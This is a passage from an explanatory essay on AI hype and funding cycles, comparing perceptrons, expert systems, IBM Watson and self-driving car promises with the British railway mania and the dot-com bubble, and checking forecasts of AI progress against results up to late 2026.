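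Exaggeration alone can't explain why Rosenblatt lost, because the winners exaggerated too. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it. Charles Rosen, whose group had built the robot in the article, told Olazaran that much of the piece was rubbish but had brought the group "a lot of notoriety". Olazaran believes that scientific disputes are settled by gathering allies, so he was likely to find that proofs mattered less than funders. But his chronology is still strong evidence that Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* justified a decline that had already begun.

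At a press event in 1958, Rosenblatt predicted that later perceptrons would recognise people, call out their names and instantly translate speech. More than fifty years later, neural networks with many layers do all of this. People who believed him in 1958 were right about what neural networks could eventually do, but badly wrong about which machine would do it and when.

### The Lighthill report

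In Britain, an official review had some of the effect that the book is supposed to have had in America. The Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess AI, and he reported in 1973. He supported industrial automation and the study of the brain, but not the ambition to unite them in a general science of machine intelligence. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM) that the council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory in Edinburgh.

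Many histories treat Lighthill's report as the start of the first "AI winter", a period when funding and interest fall sharply. Haigh thinks this winter never happened. During the supposedly worst years, membership of the main American professional group for AI rose from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 in mid-1978. Joining such a group is cheap, so the figures measure interest rather than funding. Both accounts could be partly right if a few famous laboratories, whose members later wrote the histories, lost generous grants while the rest of the field grew.

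### Expert systems and the machines built to run them

In the 1980s, companies began buying AI in quantity, mostly expert systems, which store a specialist's knowledge as rules of the form "if this, then that". A separate program, the inference engine, applies the rules to each case. "Knowledge engineers" wrote the rules by interviewing specialists, running the system on test cases and correcting the rules that caused mistakes. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, whose group built a system for diagnosing blood infections, claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional.

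The expert systems industry's showpiece was XCON, which the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to turn customers' orders into lists of compatible parts. It started with 480 rules. By DEC's own account, XCON and a sister system saved the company over $40 million a year. Haigh notes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) that almost every textbook and magazine discussion of expert systems mentioned XCON's success. Outsiders couldn't check DEC's savings, but XCON did commercial work every day, and any company with enough money could buy similar software and try it.

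*Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) puts AI investment at around $1 billion in 1985. Governments also invested, largely because they feared falling behind Japan, which had announced an ambitious programme to build a new generation of computers. Feigenbaum campaigned for a national response, and in 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, by then called DARPA, began a large programme of its own. DARPA promised Congress that the work would have military uses, and one of the tests was a self-driving vehicle.

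People in the field saw the danger early. At a conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale University described a worst case in which, within five years, the Pentagon's AI programme collapsed, every start-up failed and nobody could get money for AI work. He thought this unlikely, but much of it came true. DARPA abandoned its autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987, and the specialist AI companies were soon in trouble.

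The market for specialised computers was the first part of the industry to collapse. Researchers wrote most AI programs in a language called Lisp, and companies such as Symbolics, which grew out of MIT, sold expensive workstations that ran Lisp quickly. Manufacturers such as Sun sold general-purpose workstations to far more customers and could improve them faster, until those machines ran the same programs at much lower cost. Symbolics's product sales fell from $101.6 million in its 1986 financial year to $55.6 million in 1988. The company filed for bankruptcy protection in 1993, and its assets later sold for about $535,000, according to *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* ("We studied 914 AI companies and came to understand bubbles anew", 2026), a history of AI investment on the Chinese business site Huxiu. This collapse did not depend on disappointment with AI, since customers who were happy with their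 expert systems had just as much reason to run them on cheaper computers.

The software business failed more slowly, and customers discovered the reasons only after they had bought the software. Companies had hoped to need fewer experts, but they had to hire new ones to keep the rules up to date. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its systems. At $150,000 each, they would have cost just under $9 million a year, so the systems still paid for themselves if DEC's savings figure was right. A company with a tenth of DEC's orders might have saved a tenth as much, but it would have needed far more than a tenth of the staff.

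Senator adds that expert systems were unreliable at the edges of their knowledge and couldn't learn. Even systems that diagnosed illnesses well saved doctors little time, because diagnosis is a small part of their job. Rules survived as a feature of database software, which start-ups had begun selling at about the same time as expert systems. Databases did far better, and Haigh ranks Oracle, which sells them, among the most successful companies in the world. None of the four best-known companies that sold tools for building expert systems exists today. Attendance at the main American AI conference fell from 5,334 in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993, by Huxiu's count.

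### Watson after the quiz show

In February 2011 IBM's Watson computer system beat the two most successful players of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* About 15 million people watched, according to IEEE Spectrum's *IBM’s Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday*. The next day IBM advertised that it was exploring uses for Watson in health care, finance, law and academic work.

David Ferrucci, the scientist who led the project, had warned colleagues that Watson was built to find word patterns for one game and might fail a reading test for seven-year-olds. "It wasn't the marketing message," he told *The New York Times* ten years later. *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* (Lohr, 2021) reports that customers asked for a Watson of their own, but IBM had little to sell. IBM chose medicine as its first big market, and its chief executive, Ginni Rometty, called health care the company's "moon shot".

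Science-Based Medicine, a website run by doctors who criticise weak medical claims, describes the early reporting on Watson and cancer as overwhelmingly positive. From 2014 IBM brought clients and reporters to an "immersion room" in its New York offices. The journalist Eliza Strickland, quoted in Language Log's *Ouch*, described it as a dark space with graphics moving across curved screens. Visitors could hardly test Watson's advice on a patient there.

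IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, reached hospitals on five continents and cost $200 to $1,000 per patient. Reporters from the health news site STAT investigated it in 2017, and their article also appeared in Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. The system's recommendations came entirely from a couple of dozen doctors at one New York hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering, who told it how they would treat each kind of patient. An IBM salesperson had nonetheless claimed that it could identify new approaches to cancer care.

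IBM had not let outside scientists test whether Watson helped patients. Most published research only compared its advice with that of local doctors. They agreed in 96% of cases for some cancers in some countries, but in only about 33% in a Danish study, after which the hospital decided not to buy the system. Because Watson had learned from one hospital, these figures mostly measured how closely other doctors followed that hospital's practices, and neither shows whether the advice was good.

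The best-known failure was at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, where IBM and the hospital tried to build an advisory system with Watson that read patients' records. Watson did not handle doctors' notes well, and it lost access to the data when the hospital changed its record system. MD Anderson gave up after four years and $62 million.

IBM spent more than $4 billion buying companies with medical data. Doug Meil, a software architect who has written a memoir of the business, thinks poor management caused most of the damage. His article in Communications of the ACM, *What Happened to Watson Health?*, describes how IBM planned to rebuild all the acquired products on its own cloud and neglected the existing versions, so customers began leaving in 2017 and layoffs followed in May 2018. The promise of a great new system gave managers a reason to neglect products that already worked. In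 January 2022 IBM agreed to sell the health business to a private equity firm for an undisclosed sum, a sale Healthcare Dive attributed to the business's limited success.

By 2021 Watson was widely seen as a failure, but its technology was improving. That year the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence tested IBM's language tools for Lohr and found that they did as well as those of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and sometimes better.

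### Self-driving cars and their dates

Companies gave dates for their promises about self-driving cars, which makes the promises easier to check. In 2016 Ford said it would launch a car without a steering wheel or pedals in 2021. In 2022 Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, the company they had funded to develop the technology. General Motors said in 2017 that it would run driverless taxis in several cities in 2019, but its subsidiary Cruise began charging passengers only in June 2022, and only in San Francisco. Elon Musk predicted in 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Tesla opened a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car to monitor the driving.

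Self-driving companies in Huxiu's database raised $11.1 billion in 2021 but only $1.7 billion in 2023, in 2025 dollars. In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and California suspended the company's permits. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service at the end of 2024, after losses of more than $10 billion.

By 2026 Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, carried paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel, and Baidu ran a similar service in China. Anyone who had dismissed driverless cars as a fantasy in 2023 was also wrong. Funding recovered to $18.7 billion in the first eleven months of 2026, more than in 2021, but it went to fewer companies. From 2016 to 2021, the largest recipient, Cruise, got 23% of the funding, while from 2024 to 2026 Waymo got 68%. The technology's recovery fits Gartner's chart, but most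 of the companies that had led the boom did not recover.

### The 239 promises

For the history on Huxiu, the Chinese media account 动察Beating collected data on 914 AI companies, 1,742 funding rounds and valuations, and 239 public predictions or promises with a target year, the oldest from 1958. It reports that about 10% of the promises were kept on time.

The compilers counted 13 promises kept on time, 5 kept late, 17 partly kept and 89 not kept, so the 10% figure is 13 out of 124. The other 115 promises have no reported result, presumably because most of their dates are still in the future. If some are old promises whose outcome nobody could establish, the true rate could be higher or lower.

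How the promises were chosen matters more than the arithmetic. The compilers found their companies in industry rankings, stock-exchange listings, research reports and databases of failed companies, but they do not explain how they picked the promises. Bold forecasts that failed are easy to find because journalists keep bringing them up, while few people write about a company that promised a modest product in two years and delivered it on time. The sample also leans towards self-driving, which accounts for 95 of the 239 promises. Only 6 of those 95 came true. Musk alone made 78 of the 239.

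Leaving Musk out would barely change the result, because he kept 5 of his 78 promises on time and everyone else kept 8 of 161. But the low rate applies only to the sort of promise that gets into such a collection. It also doesn't measure how fast AI advances in general, since it leaves out surprises that nobody promised, such as ChatGPT's popularity.

The compilers' rule of thumb is that something promised in three years may take ten or more. They base it on the late promises, which took 1.8 to 3.7 times as long as planned, and on the broken ones, which are already overdue by similar multiples. One of their own examples exceeds that range. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took 39. The rule is a fair warning about promises that have already slipped, but it leaves out the ones kept on time.

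After the 2021 peak, investors mostly moved from one kind of AI to another. Funding for business software and office automation that used AI fell by 86% in two years, but total private investment in AI fell only 28%, from $145.4 billion in 2021 to $104.3 billion in 2023, and by 2025 it had reached $344.7 billion. In the compilers' account, money and people left the whole field together only once, at the end of the 1980s.

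Companies building the most advanced models raised about $1.1 billion in 2022 and $18 billion in 2023, in 2025 dollars, just as other AI companies were losing investors. Some of the money raised after ChatGPT's release probably came from investors who were leaving those other companies. Across AI companies in general, the typical gap between funding rounds stayed close to 13 months after the release until 2025, when it dropped to about 8. By then, according to Huxiu, government investment funds, cloud companies and chipmakers were investing tens of billions of dollars at a time.

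### Watching a demonstration and using a product

The clearest difference between ChatGPT and most of these cases is that the public could try ChatGPT themselves. Nobody at the 1958 press event could show the perceptron a triangle, and no *Jeopardy!* viewer could ask Watson about an illness. Before driverless taxis opened to the public, people judged them from company videos and a few supervised rides. When the demonstrator picks the task, the audience sees something close to the best case. In 1971 Terry Winograd of MIT published a conversation with a program that moved toy blocks on a screen, and textbooks reprinted it for decades. Haigh recounts that Winograd later said he had carefully scripted the conversation and that the program never worked reliably.

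ChatGPT's users chose their own questions, and millions of them compared results. That should have brought expectations closer to what the chatbot could do, at least on tasks where people can recognise a good answer. For example, a programmer can run the code it writes and see whether it works.

Using a product can also mislead people. Between 1964 and 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It looked for keywords in what the user typed and rearranged the sentence into a reply, so "I am unhappy" might prompt it to ask how long the user had been unhappy. It had no knowledge of what the words meant. People who talked to it thought it understood them, and Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Conversation alone was a poor test because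 users supplied most of the meaning themselves and never gave the program a task it could clearly fail.

Hospital staff also misunderstood Watson. A senior doctor who used it at a Florida hospital told patients that it was like a "worldwide consultation", according to Scientific American, although its recommendations came from one hospital in New York.

Rare failures are also hard to notice. If a chatbot invents a fact in one answer out of fifty, someone who asks 20 questions has a 67% chance of getting no invented facts (0.98 to the 20th power), and may miss one that does occur. The problem is worse for cars. A driverless taxi that had a serious crash every 100,000 miles would be far more dangerous than a human driver, yet a passenger who rode 1,000 miles in it would have a 99% chance of avoiding a serious crash.

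Expert systems are the strongest counterexample to the idea that access keeps expectations realistic. Companies owned the software and used it at work, but they kept buying it for several years because the cost of upkeep became clear only later. Trying ChatGPT for free for an afternoon taught people just as little about what it would cost to run as part of a business.

Trying a product can also lead people to expect too little, because they see only one version, and chatbots have improved much faster than the perceptron or Watson did. Someone who caught ChatGPT inventing references in December 2022 and never used a chatbot again had seen a real fault, but could not have predicted from it the mathematics that AI systems were doing four years later.

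## Railways and the early internet: the press, free products and investors

Researchers have not compared news coverage with prices for any of the earlier AI booms, so nobody knows how much the press contributed to them. They have made that comparison for British railways in the 1840s and internet companies in the 1990s. Both technologies succeeded, but many of their investors lost money.

### The railway mania

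A British railway company needed an Act of Parliament before it could build, because only Parliament could force landowners to sell. In 1844 and 1845 promoters launched more than 1,000 companies, and railway share prices doubled between mid-1843 and the summer of 1845. They fell steeply that autumn and ended the decade well below their 1843 level.

Spending on British railway construction peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, when the whole national budget was about £50 million, according to the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010). The same share of the American economy in 2010 would have been over $1 trillion. Nearly all the money came from individuals, including Charles Darwin, John Stuart Mill and the Brontë sisters. Charlotte Brontë wrote in 1849 that her shares, originally priced at £50, had once reached £120 and now stood at £20.

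Railway construction went on for years after share prices began to fall. Companies had already spent so much that finishing a line for a small return seemed better than abandoning it.

### Whether investors could have known

In 1845 the railways took in £6 million. Odlyzko calculates from the size of the planned network that investors were implicitly counting on revenue of about £60 million by 1850 or 1852. That was more than a tenth of the national income and as much as all the taxes people paid. The railways actually took in £15 million in 1852.

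Odlyzko argues that anyone could have used ordinary arithmetic to see that the revenue forecasts of the late 1840s were too high. Promoters employed "traffic takers" to estimate demand by counting the people and goods already using the roads and canals along a route. In the 1830s the traffic takers assumed that a railway would double the number of passengers, and their revenue forecasts proved accurate. A well-known reference book put stage-coach travel in 1834 at about 358 million passenger-miles. Twice that, at two old pence a mile, would bring in just under £6 million a year. Goods brought in a little over half as much as passengers, so the total could not be much more than £9 million. But by the late 1840s traffic takers were forecasting about £24 million. Odlyzko suspects double counting, with the promoters of several competing lines each claiming the same travellers.

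The railways earned £14.4 million in 1851, about 60% more than Odlyzko's ceiling, because the economy grew and goods traffic did much better than the method allowed. An investor who had used this method would also have been wrong, though by much less than the optimists. The optimists were right to believe in the technology, but investors had expected in six years growth that took half a century. Britain had about 24,000 miles of railway by the early 1920s, within the range the enthusiasts of 1845 had in mind, and the companies took in £109 million in 1905.

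Gareth Campbell, a finance researcher at Queen's University Belfast, disagrees that this was a bubble. According to *Railway Mania* (2011), a colleague's summary of the research, share prices were reasonable given the dividends railways were paying and would soon pay. Dividends stayed high for about 18 months after prices began to fall, then dropped from 7% in 1847 to 3% by 1850. Campbell calls the investors' error myopic rationality, meaning they valued the near future correctly but looked no further. On both accounts, investors failed to consider how thousands of miles of new line would affect profits, so the dispute is largely about whether to call that failure irrational.

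Odlyzko describes most of the investors as new to the share market. But Campbell and Turner, in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, searched investor records and found very few naive investors. Railway insiders also invested substantial sums and did no better than other experienced investors. That is easier to explain if nearly everybody made the same mistake than if promoters knowingly cheated the public.

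People who ignored warnings about railway shares in 1845 had good evidence that such warnings were worthless. Britain had already gone through a railway mania in the mid-1830s, about half the size of the one in the 1840s. Its speculative phase collapsed, but the lines then opened and did well, and Odlyzko's *This time is different* (2010) presents it as a giant speculative boom that made money for investors. The economist John Ramsay McCulloch had warned since 1832 that railway shareholders would do badly, and he was wrong for more than a decade before being right in 1846.

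### Whether the newspapers moved railway shares

In the 1840s, newspapers were the only source of financial information for most investors, and the specialist railway papers had a strong reason to keep excitement high. The largest, the *Railway Times*, earned an estimated £14,000 a week from railway companies' advertisements. If press hype can drive a boom, it should have driven the railway boom.

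Campbell, Turner and Walker (2012), in *The Role of the Media in a Bubble*, tested this with share prices for 332 railway companies over 417 weeks, from 1843 to 1850. They scanned the *Railway Times*, *The Economist*'s front page and its railway supplement, and used software to count positive words in the articles. Software can misread a phrase such as "no need for fear" as negative, and it can't tell a report of last week's events from a forecast. So the researchers also read the articles for the four years around the peak and scored each column +1, 0 or −1, with separate scores for reporting and forecasting.

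Their main equation predicts the return on railway shares in one week from events in the four weeks before it:

R(t) = Σ [ a(k) × R(t−k) + b(k) × N(t−k) + c(k) × W(t−k) + d(k) × P(t−k) ] + error, for k = 1 to 4

R is the return on railway shares, N the return on 22 large companies in other industries, W the number of words published and P how positive they were. If positive articles pushed prices up, the d terms should be positive. For the *Railway Times* they were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Its optimistic forecasts were not followed by higher returns either, and if anything returns were lower. Higher returns did seem to follow favourable reports of past events, as one would expect if readers were learning facts from them. Prices more clearly affected coverage than the reverse, since editorials became gloomier after prices fell.

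The table combines Odlyzko's figures for new lines with Campbell and colleagues' figures for the *Railway Times*. The last column gives positive words as a percentage of all words other than grammatical ones such as "the" and "and".

| Year | Miles of railway Parliament approved | Advertisements, share of the paper | Editorials, share of the paper | Positive words in editorials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
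| 1843 | 91 | 15.0% | 23.1% | 10.2% |
| 1844 | 805 | 31.8% | 16.4% | 11.0% |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 54.9% | 7.9% | 11.6% |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 23.6% | 12.8% | 11.4% |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 19.1% | 15.9% | 10.7% |

The tone of the editorials barely changed, while advertisements grew until they filled more than half the paper. Most were short prospectuses with a list of eminent supporters and a form for applying for shares. Campbell and colleagues did not score their tone, because lists of names count as neutral, but they accept that advertising may have made it easier to launch companies. The promoters' advertisements may therefore have mattered more than the journalists' writing.

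Contemporaries also blamed *The Times* for ending the boom. It published editorials on railways in 39 separate weeks, most of the later ones hostile, and *The Economist* published 16 such articles. Campbell and colleagues' event study found that railway shares rose by an average of 0.38% in the week after each paper's articles. Adjusting for movements in the rest of the market raised the figures to 0.51% and 0.69% respectively. However, prices had also been rising in the weeks before, so the editors may have written when speculation was strongest. The test can't show whether shares would have risen further without the editorials.

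The study's equation covers effects over only four weeks, so it would miss a belief that built up over two years of reading about railways. The study is good evidence that journalists could not raise or lower share prices from one week to the next, but much weaker evidence that newspapers had no part in making railways seem a sure investment.

Odlyzko has a different explanation for why the warnings failed. In July 1845 *The Times* asked where the money to build the lines would come from, and *The Economist* worried that construction would drain the country of capital. Hardly anyone asked whether the finished lines would have enough passengers. Investors who remembered the 1830s knew that a shortage of construction money could pass, and Odlyzko thinks the warnings may even have encouraged them to invest more.

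### A free browser and a share sale

In the early 1990s few people outside universities used the World Wide Web. Students at the University of Illinois wrote Mosaic, a web browser that let ordinary computer users navigate by clicking, and the university gave it away. Marc Andreessen, who had led the work, then started a company with the computer entrepreneur Jim Clark to build a better browser.

In October 1994 Mosaic Communications (1994) put a test version of its Netscape browser online, free to "individual, academic and research users", and asked for their comments. Commercial users had to pay at least $99 each. Two months later the company, now renamed Netscape (1994), released version 1.0 on slightly tighter terms. Students and staff of universities and non-profit organisations could use it free without limit, but everyone else got only a free trial, and a commercial licence cost $39.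 In practice nobody made individuals pay. Netscape still collected $365,000 in the first two weeks, according to EBSCO's *Release of Netscape Navigator 1.0*.

Sprout (1995, *The rise of Netscape*) reported that by the following summer two-thirds of the nine million browsers in use were Netscape's. The company gave its browser away to create demand for its server software, which businesses needed to publish web pages and which cost $1,495 to $50,000. Most of its income came from companies that bought browsers and servers for their internal networks. As with ChatGPT, being free does not fully explain the success, since Mosaic was free too. Netscape was faster and had encryption that let people send credit card numbers safely.

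Netscape first sold shares to the public on 9 August 1995, ten months after the first free download. It had planned to charge $14 a share but doubled the price to $28. Orders so far exceeded the shares on offer that trading was delayed by nearly two hours. The first trade was at $71 and the last of the day at $58.25, according to The 1995 Blog's *Memorable moment in an exceptional year* (2020). That made the company worth roughly $2.7 billion, or about 160 times its revenue of $16.6 million over the previous 12 months, a figure from the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on August 8th*. By comparison, OpenAI's reported valuation in early 2023 was $29 billion, nearly 1,000 times its projected revenue for 2022, according to Kahn.

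Before Netscape's share sale, millions of people were only vaguely aware of the web, and The 1995 Blog credits the sale with making them notice it. *The Wall Street Journal* observed that General Dynamics, a weapons manufacturer, had taken 43 years to reach the value that Netscape reached in "about a minute". Coverage of the first day of trading reported a price that investors had already set, so it can't have caused that price, but it may well have drawn buyers to the next internet company that sold shares.

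Microsoft then undercut Netscape's browser business by giving away its own browser, Internet Explorer. According to the findings of fact from the American government's antitrust case, on the website of the Department of Justice (2006), Microsoft's staff had considered charging for it and knew that licences brought Netscape a significant part of its revenue. Microsoft also had the browser installed on new computers. Once both companies were giving browsers away, consumers "for the most part lost all incentive to pay". Netscape's share of browser use fell from above 80% in January 1996 to 55% in November 1997, according to the findings that HackerNoon reprints. The internet provider AOL agreed to buy Netscape in November 1998.

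In January 2023, Kahn compared ChatGPT's launch with Netscape's and said that OpenAI, like Netscape, might open the way to a future in which it had no part. Almost four years later, that has not happened, and about 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week.

### News about 458 internet companies

Hundreds of internet companies followed Netscape onto the stock market. Bhattacharya, Galpin and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of the Media in the Internet IPO Bubble*, paired 458 of them with 458 companies from other industries that had also recently gone public. They read all 171,488 news items about these 916 companies from 1996 to 2000 and classed each as good, neutral or bad.

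The internet companies received more coverage than the others, and their coverage was more favourable while prices were rising and more hostile while they were falling. An earlier draft of *The Role of the Media in the Internet IPO Bubble* says that the media "hyped" good news in the boom and bad news afterwards.

From 1 January 1997 to 24 March 2000, the internet shares returned 1,646 percentage points more than the non-internet shares. Bhattacharya and colleagues found that differences in news coverage could account for 2.9% of that gap, or about 48 points. On a $100 investment, that is about $48 of a $1,646 difference. Doubling or tripling the estimate to allow for error would still leave most of the gap unexplained.

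This result has the same limitation as the 2023 Dutch newspaper study. The researchers counted only news about particular companies, so an article about the "new economy" that named none of them would not be counted, even if it persuaded readers to buy internet shares in general. Together, the two historical studies make it unlikely that favourable stories about individual companies drove either boom. They do not show whether newspapers helped to spread a general belief in the technology, which is the kind of belief that ChatGPT's coverage was most likely to affect.

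### What a new name was worth

A company can also associate itself with an exciting technology without help from journalists. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied companies that switched to internet-related names, for instance by adding ".com". According to Rau's summary, their shares gained about 74% more than normal over the ten days around the announcement.

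The share price gain from taking an internet name was about as large for companies that did little or no business online, and it did not disappear in the following months. Investors learn almost nothing about future profits from a new name, so the gain was close to pure hype. However, the companies were mostly small, and some may have announced a change of plan along with the new name. Small companies' share prices also move easily, as did the prices of the AI tokens that jumped after ChatGPT's launch. Cooper, Rau and three other colleagues later found that after the crash, investors rewarded companies for dropping internet names.

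The name study and the news study seem to conflict, since a cosmetic change had a large effect and thousands of favourable articles had a small one. One possible explanation is that buyers already believed in the internet and only needed to know which shares counted as internet shares. A new name would have shown them that, while more good news about a company already known as an internet company would have added little.

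### The crash and what was left

The Nasdaq Composite index, which includes most American technology shares, closed at a peak of 5,048.62 on 10 March 2000. History of Information's *The Beginning of the "Dot-Com Bubble"* records that it had fallen 78% to 1,114 by 9 October 2002, although the article misnames the index. The Composite did not pass its old peak until 2015, so someone who was right about the internet but bought the index at the top waited 15 years to recover the money, before dividends and inflation.

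The greatest waste was in telecommunications. According to Odlyzko, companies spent on the order of $100 billion on long-distance fibre-optic cable in the United States, and European operators spent a similar sum on licences for mobile networks. Executives at the telecoms company WorldCom had been saying that internet traffic doubled every 100 days, or grew more than twelvefold a year, when it was growing closer to twofold. As in 1845, few investors checked whether such demand was possible.

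The cable stayed in the ground, and later owners bought it cheaply and used it to carry the traffic that did eventually come. Perez describes this pattern, in which infrastructure remains in use after its investors have lost their money. The railway network of the 1840s, largely in place by 1852, lasted into the twentieth century. Amazon lost more than nine-tenths of its share value in the crash but later became one of the largest companies in the world. People also kept emailing, searching and shopping online.

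Google was the most successful free product to come out of this period, and its founders did not foresee how it would make money. Sergey Brin and Larry Page wrote in 1998 that search engines funded by advertising would be biased against their users, but they later changed their minds and funded Google that way. Odlyzko notes that it was not clear Google had a workable business until it sold shares in 2004. An investor who concluded from Netscape that free products can't earn money would have missed Google.

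### Testing the analogy with AI

In the 1840s, individuals financed the railways, and many paid only a deposit on their shares and owed the rest when the company called for it. Internet companies mostly raised money by selling shares while making losses, and telecoms companies borrowed. Much of the early money for AI came from companies that were already very profitable. Kahn calculated that the $13 billion Microsoft had committed to OpenAI by January 2023 was 15% of Microsoft's pre-tax profit for one year. A company that profitable can write off a failed project and carry on. This difference from the earlier booms was large in 2023 but has since shrunk, because the cloud companies now borrow heavily to build data centres.

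Railway receipts more than doubled between 1845 and 1851, but investors lost money because they had paid prices that assumed a tenfold increase. Similarly, having many paying customers does little to answer sceptics of AI companies, because sales must also match what investors have already built into prices. Odlyzko's test for the railways, which adds up the companies' projections, also works for AI. If five AI companies each plan on winning 40% of the market, their plans add up to 200% of it, and at least some of them must be wrong even if every forecast of the total is right. Private companies publish few projections, however, so it is hard to tell how far this has gone.

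Demand for AI is better documented than demand for fibre was in 1999, because investors can point to measured traffic. OpenRouter's weekly traffic doubled about every 80 days on average between January 2025 and July 2026, faster than the growth WorldCom's executives falsely claimed for the internet. OpenRouter may have won customers from other services, so total demand for AI has probably grown more slowly.

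The comparison is least comforting on equipment, because railway cuttings and buried cables stay useful for decades, much longer than AI chips. In their 2025 accounts, the big cloud companies mostly assumed that a server would last five or six years, and some critics think the chips lose their value sooner, since each new generation does the same work with less electricity. A company that spends $100 million on equipment must earn back $2 million a year before it makes any profit if the equipment lasts 50 years, but $20 million a year if it lasts five. Bankrupt AI companies would leave behind buildings, power connections, models and know-how, but a buyer who waited ten years for demand, as the owners of some fibre did, would find the chips obsolete. Because chips become obsolete so quickly, a glut of them would clear faster than a glut of track, which would shorten a slump.

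Free use made Netscape famous, but Microsoft, a richer rival, then took away its income by offering its own browser free. OpenAI faces the same danger from Google, which can put a chatbot in front of people who already use its other products, and from companies that let anyone download their models. A price war over chatbots would be harder to sustain, though, because every conversation uses computing power, while an extra copy of a browser cost Microsoft almost nothing. Each free user is therefore a continuing expense to OpenAI, which needs subscriptions or advertising to cover it. Roughly one in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users now pays, so free use has already brought OpenAI far more revenue than the browser ever brought Netscape.

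Chelikavada and Bennett (2025), in *Examining the Relationship between Scientific Publishing Activity and Hype-Driven Financial Bubbles*, tested whether patterns from the dot-com years could predict events in the AI boom. They mapped which scientists cited one another from 1994 to 2001 and from 2017 to 2024, and combined the maps with share indices and records of new share sales. Patterns from the first period did not predict events in the second, and the researchers concluded that AI was either a new kind of bubble or no bubble at all. The failed prediction is weak evidence about AI, because one crash is too little data to train a statistical model to recognise others.

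The railway mania of the 1830s is the best argument against predicting AI's future from the railway mania of 1845 or the dot-com bubble of 2000. It too had wild speculation, vocal critics and a collapse in enthusiasm, but its investors ended up making money because the passengers came. An investor in the slump that followed would have seen much the same things as one in late 1845, and could have told the two situations apart only by the traffic figures.

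## Forecasts, results and market prices up to December 2026

Four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, people can check many of the expectations it raised against results. Most people who made testable forecasts of AI capabilities underestimated them. The financial results are harder to judge. AI companies have earned more than forecasters expected, but only much larger revenues could pay for the data centres the industry is building, and AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026.

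### Forecasts of what the models would do

In a March 2025 article, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030. Many readers thought he had fallen for AI executives' hype. In October 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared that article and other people's forecasts with 18 months of results. Todd concluded that nearly everyone, including himself, had expected too little progress.

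Most of the other forecasts come from LEAP, a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). Todd joined the panel in August 2025. He also used a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers and *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
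|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of contest programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Longest task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
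| Share of work tasks people do with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | OpenAI announced a solution in September 2026 |

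Annualised revenue is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel on both benchmarks, so most of the others missed by more. The public and the superforecasters did worst. AI experts came closer but also guessed too low, and for the most part only company leaders were too optimistic. Todd reckons that allowing six to 18 months for anything those leaders promised in six would have worked pretty well. That is up to three times the promised time, not far from the 1.8 to 3.7 times that Huxiu's compilers found for promises that companies kept late.

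The researchers' mathematics forecast missed by the most. They were asked about problems as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds, it came about 28 years before the median forecast. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted it, in July 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

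Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread the shape of the curve. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a benchmark score that doubles from 2% to 4% will later double from 10% to 20% in the same amount of time, but people tend to expect the next gain to be another two points.

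### How much the choice of forecasts matters

Todd wrote two months before the end of 2026, when several of the forecasts fell due, so the count of misses is biased towards forecasts that were too low. If a score was forecast to reach 32% by December and reaches 94% in September, the forecast is already wrong, but a forecast that is too high can't be shown to be wrong until December is over. The one number Todd fears he set too high, a median of $225 billion for the leading AI companies' annualised revenue at the end of 2026, therefore can't be judged yet.

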